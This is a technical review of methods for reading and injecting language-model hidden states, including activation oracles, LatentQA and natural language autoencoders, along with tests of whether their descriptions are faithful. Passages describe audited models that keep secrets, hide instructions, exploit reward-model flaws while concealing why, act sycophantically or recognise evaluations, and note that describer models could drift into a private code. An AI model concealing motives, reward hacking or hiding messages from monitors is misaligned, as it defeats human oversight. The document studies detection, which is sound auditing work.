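Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, gave one model a sentence such as "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens" and asked another which country Alice was in. They replaced the second model's hidden state at the last token of the question with the first model's hidden state at the last token of the sentence, both at layer 26. With two copies of Llama-3.1-8B, the second model answered correctly 83% of the time, compared with 77% when the first model wrote it a message and 2% with no communication. A single model given both prompts scored 86%, so the one hidden state carried nearly all the information needed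 to answer.

Layer 26 of 32 is late for an injection, but it can work here because the vector enters at the position that produces the first word of the answer. Ramesh and Li chose the layer using the same games they scored, so the scores are slightly inflated.

Ramesh and Li's evidence for passing states between different models is weaker. To send a 3,072-number state from Llama-3.2-3B to Llama-3.1-8B, they overwrote the last 3,072 of the 4,096 entries in the larger model's state, without learning a map between the two models. Accuracy was higher than either model's alone on all seven benchmarks. On college biology, for example, it rose from the larger model's 50% to 78%. This is surprising, because nothing in training makes the entries of one model line up with those of another. They suggest that replacing only one token's state does little damage, or that different models may learn similar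 representations.

The injection may also have changed the form of the answers. Guessing on four-option multiple-choice questions gives 25%, but the smaller model alone scored 11% on college biology and 0% on professional law, where the larger model scored 20%. Both must often have failed to answer in the expected form, so an injection that only changed how an answer began could raise the score without passing on any knowledge. Injecting random vectors of the same length, as Zhang and Xin did, would help separate these explanations.

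Other systems learn how to connect the two networks. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) describes a trained adapter that passes one agent's final hidden states into another's input. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) transforms one model's key-value cache, the stored vectors that later tokens attend to, and merges it with another model's cache. The paper reports better accuracy than when the models exchange text.

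*StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires no training. Its agents share the same weights, but they send final-layer states to the input, where the model normally receives token embeddings. In Qwen3-4B, these state vectors are on average about 140 times as long as token embeddings. The method takes the last 64 states of a message and rotates them to match the embeddings of the same 64 tokens. It then corrects their length and moves each one 30% of the way towards the nearest token embedding.

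On five benchmarks, Qwen3-4B agents averaged 82.4% with this method and 78.9% with text. The average fell to 79.5% without the length correction and to 80.2% without the last step. Using ordinary regression instead of the rotation gave 74.9%, and random vectors gave 48.8%. Peng and colleagues attribute the improvement over text to information in the hidden states that the tokens don't contain.

There is a mathematical reason to doubt this. Before fitting the rotation, the method rescales both sets of vectors so that no direction dominates. With only 64 vectors in a 2,560-dimensional space, this puts all the vectors in a set at almost the same distance from one another, apart from repeated tokens. Any two such sets can be rotated onto each other almost exactly, whatever they originally contained, so the result should be close to the embeddings of the 64 tokens, which ordinary text would have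 supplied. But regression should also produce vectors close to those embeddings, so this doesn't explain why regression did so much worse. Giving the second agent the last 64 tokens as text would show whether the hidden states add anything.

In one medical example, the second agent used the term "koilonychia", which didn't appear in the last 16 tokens of the message. Peng and colleagues present this as information recovered from the hidden states. But those 16 tokens named Plummer-Vinson syndrome, and koilonychia is a textbook sign of that condition, so the second agent could have supplied the term from its own knowledge.

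## Training a model to read injected vectors

An unmodified model often fails to describe what a vector contains. A trained reader is a copy of a model fine-tuned to describe injected vectors or answer questions about them. In the test by Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, a trained reader did much better than an unmodified model. Training one can take about ten to several hundred GPU-hours, so it is mostly worthwhile for someone who will use the reader many times.

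Methods that need less compute are enough for some purposes. A linear probe is usually the better choice for detecting one known property, such as whether a statement is true. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that extra training on narrow tasks consistently failed to make readers better than simple probes. An adapter may do as well as fine-tuning for getting short descriptions of one kind of vector, as Pepper and colleagues found with Wikipedia topics.

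A trained reader is most useful when the questions are open-ended or not known in advance. It can also read hidden states from later fine-tuned versions of the same model, so an auditor doesn't need a new reader for each version.

### LatentQA: questions about a hidden instruction

Fine-tuning needs examples with correct answers, but nobody knows the correct description of a hidden state. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026), in *LatentQA*, got around this by controlling what the model had been told:

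1. Another language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, writes an instruction (such as to be a pirate) and a user message to follow it (such as a question about the colour of the sky).
2. It also writes questions and answers about the instruction's effects, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate".
3. The model under study processes the instruction and the message, and the researchers save its hidden states after layer 15.
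4. A copy of that model receives the saved states at placeholder tokens, followed by a question, and learns to produce the answer.

The dataset has 16,732 examples. The instruction sets a goal in 4,670 of them, sets a persona in 3,359, and supplies information in 8,703.

If the reader always received the hidden states of the instruction itself, it could learn to copy words rather than interpret the states, because the state at "pirate", for example, still contains much of that word's embedding. For part of the data, Pan and colleagues therefore inject only the states from the user's message. These still contain information about the instruction because attention has carried it there.

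They also tried 25 combinations of source and injection layer on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. With states from layer 15, the held-out loss was 1.013 when they injected at layer 0 (the output of the first transformer layer), 1.076 at layer 15 and 1.269 at layer 30. Once a model has trained on injected vectors, having more layers left to process them seems to matter more than injecting them at the layer they came from, where the coordinates match.

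Pan and colleagues tested the reader by telling the model to pretend to be one of 25 people or characters, then giving it ordinary requests. They injected only the hidden states from the user's messages. The requests were the same for every persona, so their wording could not reveal the persona. GPT-4 then used the reader's answers to pick a persona from the list.

| Size of both models | Varied list of personas | List of scientists |
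|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 30% | 12% |
| 3 billion | 96% | 88% |
| 8 billion | 100% | 92% |

When GPT-4 instead saw the whole conversation, including the model's replies, it scored 2.7 percentage points lower than the 8-billion-parameter reader on the varied list and 18.7 points lower on the scientists. SelfIE, which uses an unmodified model, scored more than 75 points lower on both. The model under study and its reader increased in size together in this test, so the improvement with size could come from more readable hidden states, better readers, or both.

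The reader also averaged 70% on six attribute tasks from the *Patchscopes* tests, compared with 32% for injection into the unmodified model. Pan and colleagues report a 32-point gain over linear probes, but they took the probe scores from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, who measured them on GPT-J, an older model. That gain therefore reflects the difference in models as well as methods.

A trained reader can also help change a model. Pan and colleagues chose a question and the answer they wanted, such as that the assistant is unbiased. They then used gradient descent to update the weights of the model under study so that the reader became more likely to give that answer. On a test with pairs of sentences, the model favoured the stereotyped sentence in 60.9% of pairs, down from 64.3%.

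All the training data concern three kinds of instructions, which limits what the reader model learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still lists generalization among LatentQA's technical challenges.

### Activation oracles: more varied training

Karvonen and colleagues tried to solve this problem by training on several very different tasks. They call the resulting readers activation oracles. The training set has about one million examples:

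| Task | Examples | What the reader has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Write the tokens that came just before or after the injected states |
| Classification | 336,000 | Answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a review is positive |
| Questions about instructions | 64,000 | Answer questions from the LatentQA dataset |

Context prediction needs no labels, because the tokens to predict come from the text itself. The researchers used equal amounts of web text and chat conversations. The tokens to predict never overlap with those that the hidden states came from, so the model reading the states has to use the information they contain about the surrounding text.

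The researchers made two choices in the classification data to prevent shortcuts. The reader generalized poorly when the state always came from the same position, so they varied the position among the last few tokens. They also supplied only one hidden state in two-thirds of the examples, because a reader given states from a whole passage could often reconstruct the text and classify that instead.

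They train the reader by low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W and learns a small correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

Here B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the correction has rank 64, B and A together contain 2 × 4,096 × 64 = 524,288 numbers, about 3% as many as W. Turning the correction off recovers the original model, so one copy in memory can both produce the hidden states and be trained to read them. Training took about 10 hours on one H100 GPU for Qwen3-8B, and 90 GPU-hours on the newer H200 for Llama-3.3-70B.

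### Extracting secrets from a model

The strongest tests of these readers used models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Each of 20 Gemma models gave hints about a secret word without stating it. A Llama model followed instructions written in base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits, but would not reveal them. Karvonen and colleagues prompted each model to reveal its secret, injected the hidden states from that prompt into the reader, and asked the reader a direct question such as "What is the secret word in this text?"

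The reader named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. It recovered the hidden instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. The best earlier method on both tasks was based on the logit lens. The reader also did better than earlier methods at finding out which gender a model assumed its user to have.

The secret-word result is more informative than the hidden-instruction result, although 21% is low. The secret word appeared nowhere in the prompt, and the reader had trained only on the original Gemma model, so it could not have learned the secrets that way. A correct answer had to come from the injected states or from a guess. The hidden instructions, however, were in the prompt in encoded form. The Llama model had to decode them to follow them, so the reader may have succeeded by reconstructing the decoded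 text.

On one of the three tasks, a method that used only the model's output did better than the reader, which had access to the model's internals. That method started a user message with words like "The secret is" and let the model complete it.

Readers did better when their training data were more varied. Karvonen and colleagues compared an untrained model with readers trained on one, two or all three tasks, in 12 combinations of model and test. The full mixture did best in ten and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two. To separate variety from quantity, they also trained two Qwen3-8B readers on 400,000 examples each. The reader trained on 60% context prediction data did better on most tests than the one trained only on questions and classification, even though it saw far fewer questions. Training on all one million examples gave the best results overall.

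But the benefit depended on the model. On the secret-keeping tests, a reader trained only on LatentQA's questions already did about as well as the best earlier interpretability methods. It was also more sensitive to training settings, scoring 91% on the gender task at the best learning rate and 65% at the second best.

Karvonen and colleagues warn that their reader models often guess, because they were not trained to express uncertainty. They also note that simply prompting a model can be enough. In an informal test, a reader model could detect from one hidden state that a model was making something up, but prompting also did well.

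### Better questions for activation oracles

*Building Better Activation Oracles* attributes some of this guessing to the LatentQA questions. Many are about details of a complicated instruction, and the injected states may not contain those details. A reader trained on questions it can't answer may learn to guess or to give vague answers that are hard to prove wrong.

The researchers replaced these with questions about the model's own reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 takes reasoning written by the model under study, splits it in two, and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from its hidden states. For example, the states might already reflect a step the model is about to write.

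On the paper's benchmark, this change alone raised the score of a Qwen3-8B reader from 0.244 to 0.310. Using the model's own outputs instead of web text for context prediction, with no other change, raised it from 0.244 to 0.274. Combining these changes with states from five layers and a stronger injection raised it to 0.435.

The same researchers designed the benchmark and the new training data with the same faults in mind, so the gain may be smaller on other tests. They describe the improvement as marginal in capability and substantial in usability. Vagueness was one of the faults they targeted, and the score for giving specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205.

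They also found that a test can underestimate what a reader has learned, depending on how researchers use the reader. When asked why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, the original reader scored 1.26 out of 5 with the hidden state of the last token and 2.10 with the hidden states of the last 50 tokens. An unmodified Qwen3-8B given the full text scored lower than 2.10.

The Qwen readers tend to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the original reader was right only 50% of the time. But it gave "Yes" a higher probability for the sycophantic example than for the non-sycophantic one in 83% of pairs, so comparing these probabilities is much more informative than counting the answers.

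### Natural language autoencoders

LatentQA and activation oracles can only train on questions whose answers someone can work out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid this limit with natural language autoencoders, which use the hidden state itself as the correct answer. A describing model D turns a hidden state h into text z, and a rebuilding model R has to recover h from z alone. R is a copy of the original model cut off after the source layer, with a learned affine map at the end.

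Both models train to reduce the same loss, the average squared distance between the original state and the rebuilt one:

L = average of |h − R(z)|², where z is a text sampled from D(h)

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this error with that of always guessing the average state h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Suppose the only two hidden states are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Their average is (0.7, 0.7), at a squared distance of 0.02 from each. If the rebuilt vectors have an average squared error of 0.005, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.005/0.02 = 0.75. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, so a large component shared by the hidden states can't inflate the FVE the way it inflates cosine similarity.

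Training has two stages. In the supervised stage, Claude Opus 4.5 reads text snippets and summarizes the features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. D learns to produce these summaries from the hidden state at the end of each snippet, and R learns to produce the hidden state from the summary. This stage typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

The next stage needs no summaries. Because z consists of separate tokens chosen by sampling, gradients can't flow from R's error back through the text to D. The researchers therefore train D by reinforcement learning, while R continues to learn by ordinary regression. In the versions for open models, each step works as follows:

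1. D writes several descriptions of the same hidden state.
2. R turns each description into a vector.
3. D becomes more likely to write the descriptions that gave a smaller error than the others in the group.
4. R adjusts its weights to reduce its error on these descriptions.

The FVE grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps and reached 0.6 to 0.8 in the autoencoders the researchers evaluated.

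### Why the descriptions might not be readable

The loss doesn't require z to make sense to a person. D and R train together, so they could develop a private code in which meaningless strings stand for particular vectors. This seems to have begun in some early runs without the supervised stage, where the text became garbled while the FVE rose. The supervised stage gives D a starting point of readable summaries, and the training also penalizes D for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

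Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French before giving them to R. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of what R uses must be in the ordinary meaning of the text. But the writing got steadily worse during training, and the researchers think that enough optimization would probably produce a hidden code.

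D could also get a low error by copying the source text. It sometimes quotes whole sentences, but it can't always copy the whole text, because its descriptions are under 500 tokens and many hidden states come from longer texts.

The researchers tested three Claude models on cases where they knew what a hidden state should contain, and the descriptions became more informative during training. Some gains were small, such as Claude Opus 4.6's rise from 83% to 86% on classification questions. The descriptions also contain confabulations, and false claims about the source text were about as common at the end of training as at the start.

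### Finding a hidden motive

To test whether the descriptions help in an audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits flaws in reward models. Other researchers had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 such flaws. The model learned to act on 47 of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why. An AI agent investigated the model and succeeded if it discovered that the odd behaviours came from the model's knowledge of these flaws.

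The agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of its investigations when it could use the autoencoder but not the training data, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Without the autoencoder it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to show one of its odd behaviours, and it appeared in the autoencoder's descriptions as a known bias of reward models.

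However, the describing model started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had also learned about the invented study. It could have mentioned reward models from its own knowledge rather than from the injected state. The description would still help an auditor, but this possibility makes it weaker evidence of what the injected state contained. Karvonen and colleagues' secret-word test doesn't have this problem, because their reader never trained on the secrets.

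The autoencoder's advantage also depended on which training data the agent could search. When the agent could search only the pretraining data, it found the documents about the study easily and the autoencoder gave no benefit. The autoencoder helped when the agent could search all the training data, because the agent then tended to look in the later stages of training, where the documents weren't. The autoencoder didn't help the agent find significantly more of the odd behaviours.

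Descriptions can also lead researchers to questions they hadn't thought to ask. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language well before the model began its reply, often before anything in the prompt hinted at it. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. These examples confirmed the explanation independently of the descriptions.

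The researchers also searched the descriptions for signs that Opus 4.6 recognized safety and capability tests as tests. Anthropic reports such signs on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. On all eleven tests, the rate fell or stayed the same after the researchers rewrote the prompts to be more realistic. Some descriptions only named the benchmark's format, which does not show that the model believed it was being tested. The researchers therefore use the rates to compare conditions, not to estimate how often the model held that belief.

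The method takes a lot of compute to train and to use. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning stage took 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100 GPUs each (576 GPU-hours) and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about 5 million tokens.

### Predictive concept decoders

The readers so far don't show which part of a vector led to an answer. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, make this easier to trace by passing each hidden state through a sparse bottleneck. An encoder compares the state a with 32,768 learned directions, or concepts, keeps the 16 with the highest scores and combines them into a new vector:

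a′ = W_emb × Top16(W_enc a + b)

The reader, called a decoder, receives a′ instead of a. It is a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with low-rank fine-tuning, and the vectors enter at layer 0. The encoder never receives the question, so it has to keep information that is useful for many different questions.

The researchers first train the encoder and decoder together on web text. The original model reads 32 tokens, the encoder compresses the hidden states of the last 16, and the decoder predicts the 16 tokens that follow. The researchers then freeze the encoder and fine-tune the decoder on questions about what the original model assumes about its user, such as whether the user has a job.

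During a run on 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts stopped appearing among the top 16 for any token. Adding a loss term that nudges unused concepts towards hidden states they nearly match kept more than 90% in use.

On questions about users' age and gender, which were not in the fine-tuning data, the decoder matched a LatentQA reader once it had trained on at least 36 million tokens. In another test, prompts tricked the model into giving dangerous instructions, and the decoder had to describe what the model was about to do. With one type of trick, the decoder identified the harmful request 50% of the time, compared with less than 30% for the other methods. But the bottleneck can discard important information. With another type of trick, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success rate, even though it had never trained without one.

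The main benefit is that a researcher can compare the decoder's answer with the active concepts. For example, Llama sometimes outputs that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Times and dates appeared in about 30% of the decoder's answers about such questions, and concepts related to dates were among the most active more than 90% of the time. Earlier work found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error, which supports the answers that mentioned dates.

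The evidence is weaker for a claim about why the model refuses harmful requests. The decoder's output mentioned legal liability about half the time, and in 48 of 50 cases the label of an active concept included legal contexts. But that label also included full stops, which appear in almost any text. Huang and colleagues treat the match as independent support, but a comparison with harmless prompts would show whether the concept is related to refusal.

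More training may not improve the concepts much. Their interpretability stopped improving noticeably at around 100 million tokens, and ordinary sparse autoencoders with 50 active features overtook them.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Training data | Reported scale or cost | Answers chosen questions | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentQA | 16,732 synthetic conversations with questions and answers | Four A100 GPUs for an 8B model | Yes | Picked the right scientist from 25 in 92% of cases |
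| Activation oracle | About one million examples, 60% of them without labels | 10 GPU-hours for an 8B model, 90 for a 70B model | Yes | Named a secret word in 21% of cases, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method |
| Natural language autoencoder | Summaries by another model, then unlabelled text | 576 GPU-hours for the second stage on a 27B model | Only after further training | Found a hidden motive in 12–15% of investigations, against under 3% without it |
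| Predictive concept decoder | Web text, then questions about users | 72 million tokens of web text for an 8B model | Yes | Matched LatentQA on questions about users, with concepts to check answers against |

For most purposes, an activation oracle is the sensible starting point because it takes little compute to train and answers questions directly. However, a question can suggest an answer. If a researcher asks whether a model thinks its user is Russian, the oracle may answer yes because the question makes that plausible. An autoencoder avoids this problem because it produces descriptions without being asked a question, which also makes it more useful to someone who doesn't yet know what to ask.

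Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to combine the two by fine-tuning describing models for Opus 4.6 on LatentQA's questions. The resulting readers did better than one trained on the questions alone. But readers first trained to reproduce the tokens before a hidden state, a simpler task that takes less compute, were often about as good. After two or three million examples of that training, though, some readers ignored the question on one test and tried to reproduce the preceding text instead. Small changes in a question's wording also raised or lowered scores by up to 10%, regardless of the reader's initial training.

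## Checking that the description comes from the vector

A reader model writes fluent text whether or not it has decoded the vector. Parts of its description may come only from the wording of the question or from text it has already written. The model may also reconstruct the source text and answer from that, or get the subject right but add false details. These problems need separate tests, because a description can pass one test and fail another.

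### Words that follow from other words

After a model describing a vector writes a correct word, it tends to continue with whatever usually comes next. Chen and colleagues give the example of a hidden state that a model describes as "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". The hidden state might contain all of this, or only "Mount Everest", with the model adding a typical remark.

Their relevancy score helps to separate the two. It compares each word's probability with and without the vector, keeping the prompt and the earlier words the same:

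relevancy = P(word | prompt, earlier words, vector) − P(word | prompt, earlier words)

Suppose "Mount" has a probability of 0.60 with the vector and 0.01 without it. Its score is 0.59, so the word depends on the vector. If "attraction" has a probability of 0.90 with the vector and 0.88 without it, its score is only 0.02, because the earlier words already make it likely.

The score measures only how much the vector influenced each word. A word can score low even if the vector contains the information it expresses. For example, "Everest" is likely to follow "Mount" with or without the vector, so it may score lower than "Mount" even if the vector identifies the mountain. A word with a high score can also be wrong, since a vector from a text about Korean history could raise the probability of the wrong king's name.

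### Guesses that don't need the vector

A reader can also answer correctly from its own knowledge. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tested activation oracles on Qwen models that censor politically sensitive topics. Across three topics, an oracle detected the censorship in five of nine attempts with hidden states and seven of nine without them. The oracle was a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, so it already had the censored facts, and its training seems to have weakened the censorship. These results show that the oracle can answer correctly without hidden states, though nine attempts are too few to show that including them made it less accurate.

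In another test, the researchers gave a model arithmetic problems and asked an oracle which number the model was about to output. The oracle kept answering 10 or 12, whether the right answer was 138 or −8,369. A single answer can look reasonable, so the fault only becomes obvious when someone compares answers for different inputs.

The following controls make that comparison systematic. Each keeps the question the same and changes what the reader receives.

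| What the reader receives | What it means if the answer stays the same | Who used this control |
|---|---|---|
| No vector, with the placeholder left as it is | The question or the reader's own knowledge is enough | Jakkli and colleagues |
| A random vector of equal norm | The answer doesn't depend on the vector's direction | Zhang and Xin |
| A hidden state from another input | The answer doesn't depend on this particular input | Zhang and Xin |
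| The source text in words, with no vector | Anyone with the text could have given the answer | Li and colleagues; Jakkli and colleagues |

Zhang and Xin tested whether one model could help another answer questions, and they chose each control to rule out one other explanation. In one control, they injected the receiving model's own hidden states back into their original places, which should change nothing unless the code has a fault. Using random and swapped vectors to check written descriptions is ordinary experimental practice, as is keeping the sampling settings the same and repeating every control on many inputs.

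A hidden state from another input is usually a fairer comparison than a random vector, which may make a reader produce nonsense simply because it is unlike anything the reader normally receives. The other input should have a different known answer. It's also worth checking that every vector was actually swapped. In Zhang and Xin's test, 13 of the 396 questions had no partner with a prompt of the same length, so they kept their own vectors. Leaving those questions out didn't change the conclusion.

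### Reconstructing the source text

A hidden state contains a lot of information about the text that produced it. In text inversion, a reader reconstructs that text and answers from it. Swapping the vector would change the answer, so the first three controls in the table can't detect text inversion. But a researcher usually has the source text already and could answer from it directly, so the reader's answer reveals nothing new about the model.

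Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internals but not from the model's inputs and outputs. They found that common tests of readers don't require privileged information. On the six attribute tasks, Ministral-8B got 68% right when given only the source text and the question. A trained reader for the same model got 61%, and injection without training got 27%. With Llama, using the text alone worked as well as using the trained reader.

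They then trained one model to rebuild the source text from hidden states at layer 15 (text inversion), and gave the imperfect result to a Llama model that received no vectors. That model answered correctly 64% of the time on average, compared with 61% for a trained reader that received hidden states from the same layer. This doesn't prove that the trained reader also reconstructs the text, but these tasks can't rule it out.

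Text inversion can be useful when it is the stated aim, because anyone with the source text can check the reconstruction against it. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes readers that learn only to reconstruct the source text. After another round of training on better and worse outputs, a reader with 0.6 billion parameters scored 0.409 on questions about Llama's hidden states, compared with 0.374 for a reader of the same size trained directly on questions.

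Testing whether a reader can do more than this requires cases where the nearby text is the same but the model's internal state should differ. Jakkli and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of problems, leaving a key detail out of one problem in each pair. For example, one version gave the length and width of a swimming pool, and the other gave only its area. They took 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", from the model's reasoning about the complete problems and inserted them into its reasoning about the incomplete ones. They then gave an activation oracle the hidden states from these phrases.

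The oracle reported missing information for 59% of the phrases from complete problems and 57% of the same phrases in incomplete ones. It classified the phrase the same way in both versions in 53 of 54 cases. This is good evidence that the oracle relied on the words, but it would be stronger if a probe showed that the hidden states differed depending on whether information was missing. If the model doesn't represent the missing detail while processing a neutral phrase, no oracle could detect it from the hidden states for that phrase.

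They also tested explanations of why a model was about to reconsider its reasoning. They took cases that the oracle had explained correctly and edited the earlier reasoning so that the model would reconsider for a different reason, without changing the tokens that supplied the hidden states. The oracle gave the new reason in 8 of 15 cases, but in all 8 it only restated a word from just before those tokens.

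The same oracles did much better at detecting a vector that the researchers had added. Jakkli and colleagues added a weak "pirate" direction to a model's hidden states, which barely changed its text. Another language model found nothing unusual in the text, but the oracle's output mentioned "the mysteries of the sea". Text inversion can't explain this, because the text contained nothing about the sea. Activation oracles can report some information that isn't in the text, although a single added direction is probably much easier to detect than a model's reasons for changing its mind.

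### PersonaQA: facts that are only in the weights

Li and colleagues designed the PersonaQA dataset to test whether a reader can find facts that a model has learned but aren't in the prompt. They invented people and gave each a country, a favourite kind of music, and a favourite food, drink, sport and board game. They fine-tuned a model on biographies of these people and interviews with them, but didn't train the reader on this material. They then gave the reader hidden states from prompts that named a person without giving the answers.

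There are three versions. In the original, the attributes fit stereotypes about the person's name, so a reader could guess some of them. The shuffled version reassigns the attributes at random, and the fantasy version uses invented names and attributes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama, averaged over the six attributes.

| Version | Text only | Injection without training | Trained reader |
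|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Shuffled | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The trained reader rarely succeeded once it could no longer use stereotypes to guess the answers. When it was given hidden states from the model that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones. Injection without training probably reached 12% by luck. Its correct answers were mostly about sports and board games, which have few common answers, and it had one attempt for every injection layer.

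In a reverse experiment, Li and colleagues trained the reader on fantasy facts and gave it hidden states from a model that had never learned them. The reader still got about 27% right, although those hidden states couldn't have contained the facts. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values. But an auditor could easily mistake such answers for evidence about the model.

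Karvonen and colleagues responded with their own 100-person version of PersonaQA, based on the shuffled design. They injected hidden states from the prompt "My name is" followed by the person's name. On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full training data for activation oracles. On Claude Haiku 3.5, it was 35%.

The oracles had never trained on these people, so the improvement is evidence that they read some facts from the hidden states. Many attribute values belonged to only three to five of the 100 people. Always giving one of these values would be right 3% to 5% of the time, so 14% is clearly better than guessing. But several things make the results hard to interpret:

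- Nobody knows how high a perfect reader would score. There were too few examples of each attribute to train a linear probe, and on a related dataset from Li and colleagues, a probe reached only about 25%.
- The fine-tuned models had learned the facts in a fragile way. They answered over 80% of open questions correctly, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions.
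- On Haiku, the different mixtures of training data gave about the same accuracy, so the 35% isn't evidence that more varied training helps.

Secret words provide a similar test for natural language autoencoders. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) covers twelve models whose output hints at a word but never includes it. The describing models, which were trained on the original versions of these twelve, produced the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. They couldn't have copied it from the text, where it never appears, but they might have guessed it from the hints. A useful control would be to give the same hints, in words, to a model that receives no vectors.

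### Vague and invented answers

Some answers are too vague to test. Jakkli and colleagues asked activation oracles 77 questions about a model's reasoning on mathematics, physics and logic problems. Another language model judged 49.4% of the answers vague or generic. A typical answer was that the model was uncertain about its initial calculation, which could be true of almost any calculation.

More specific answers were often wrong. When the model was solving a problem about arranging plates around a table, an oracle's answer mentioned the letters in the word "BANANA". For a problem about ice cubes in a frying pan, its answer mentioned fish in a pond and eggs laid by hens. The first answer still correctly identified the problem as one about arrangements, so a wrong answer can contain some information from the vector.

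The scoring method can also hide information. On the sycophancy test in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, the oracle that was right only half the time had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.83. The AUC is the share of pairs of one positive and one negative example in which the positive one gets the higher score, so a general preference for "No" doesn't affect it.

That paper suggests that this problem largely explains the poor results on sycophancy from Jakkli and colleagues. But Jakkli and colleagues also reported an AUC of about 0.55 to 0.60, so a preference for "No" can't be the whole explanation unless they calculated the AUC from the final answers. A probe they trained on the same hidden states had an AUC of 0.77, though that figure is probably too high because they tested the probe on its training data.

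For open questions, a simple remedy is to sample several answers and keep only those that agree. In the secret-word test in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, an oracle was right 46.6% of the time without filtering. When the researchers took ten samples and required at least eight to agree, precision rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items remained. About 18% of all items were therefore both kept and correct (0.194 × 0.943), so the filter discarded roughly three in five of the correct answers. That may suit an auditor who needs only a few reliable leads.

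Agreement between samples only helps with errors that vary from one sample to the next. An oracle that answers "10" to every arithmetic problem would show perfect agreement. Researchers therefore need to check that the agreed answer changes when the vector comes from a different input.

The wording of the question also affected several scores in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, though it affected AUC less than accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two versions of each question for their secret-keeping tests and chose between them using separate validation prompts, which avoids picking the wording that happens to do best on the final test.

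### False details in free descriptions

A natural language autoencoder receives no question, but it still invents details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another language model split the descriptions into separate claims and check them against the source text. Claims about the general theme were supported more often than claims about names or details. For example, one description from a text about Korean historical records named a specific set of records that the text didn't mention.

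For Claude Opus 4.6, the text supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about people, places or other entities, and 24% of claims about details, according to *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026). These rates cover only claims that someone can check against the text, not claims about the model's own reasoning, which auditors usually care about most.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the hidden states of the last ten tokens in each text and found that claims repeated across several of these descriptions were more likely to be true. They also deleted one claim at a time and measured how much less accurate the vector rebuilt from the description became. Deleting true claims reduced accuracy more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to judge individual claims.

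Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can identify a vector without describing it correctly, so rebuilding the vector accurately doesn't show that the whole description is correct. Suppose a describing model calls every text about Korea a text about Japan, and vice versa. The rebuilding model could learn this code and recover the vectors perfectly, although every description would be false.

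*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests something close to this by training two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B. One started from ordinary summaries of the source text, and the other from summaries that another language model had deliberately filled with false statements.

| Initial summaries | Variance explained after training | Plausible claims after initial training | Plausible claims at the end |
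|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 68% | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two versions rebuilt vectors almost equally well, although over 99% of the second version's claims were implausible. Further training of the ordinary version made its rebuilt vectors more accurate but its claims less plausible. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 explained 61% of the variance, less than either version, but its claims were far more accurate. The variance explained is therefore a poor guide to whether to believe a description.

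One reason may be that the false summaries still quoted the last word of the source text correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which covers the last token, explained 67% of the variance. A few correct words may therefore be enough to rebuild most of the vector, even if the rest of the description is wrong.

Training removes some kinds of nonsense. When the researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every initial summary, it disappeared from the descriptions within 100 steps. The sentence was the same for every vector, so it took up space without helping the reconstruction. False claims that vary with the vector don't have this disadvantage. These experiments used one small model and a reduced dataset, so the exact rates may not apply to larger models.

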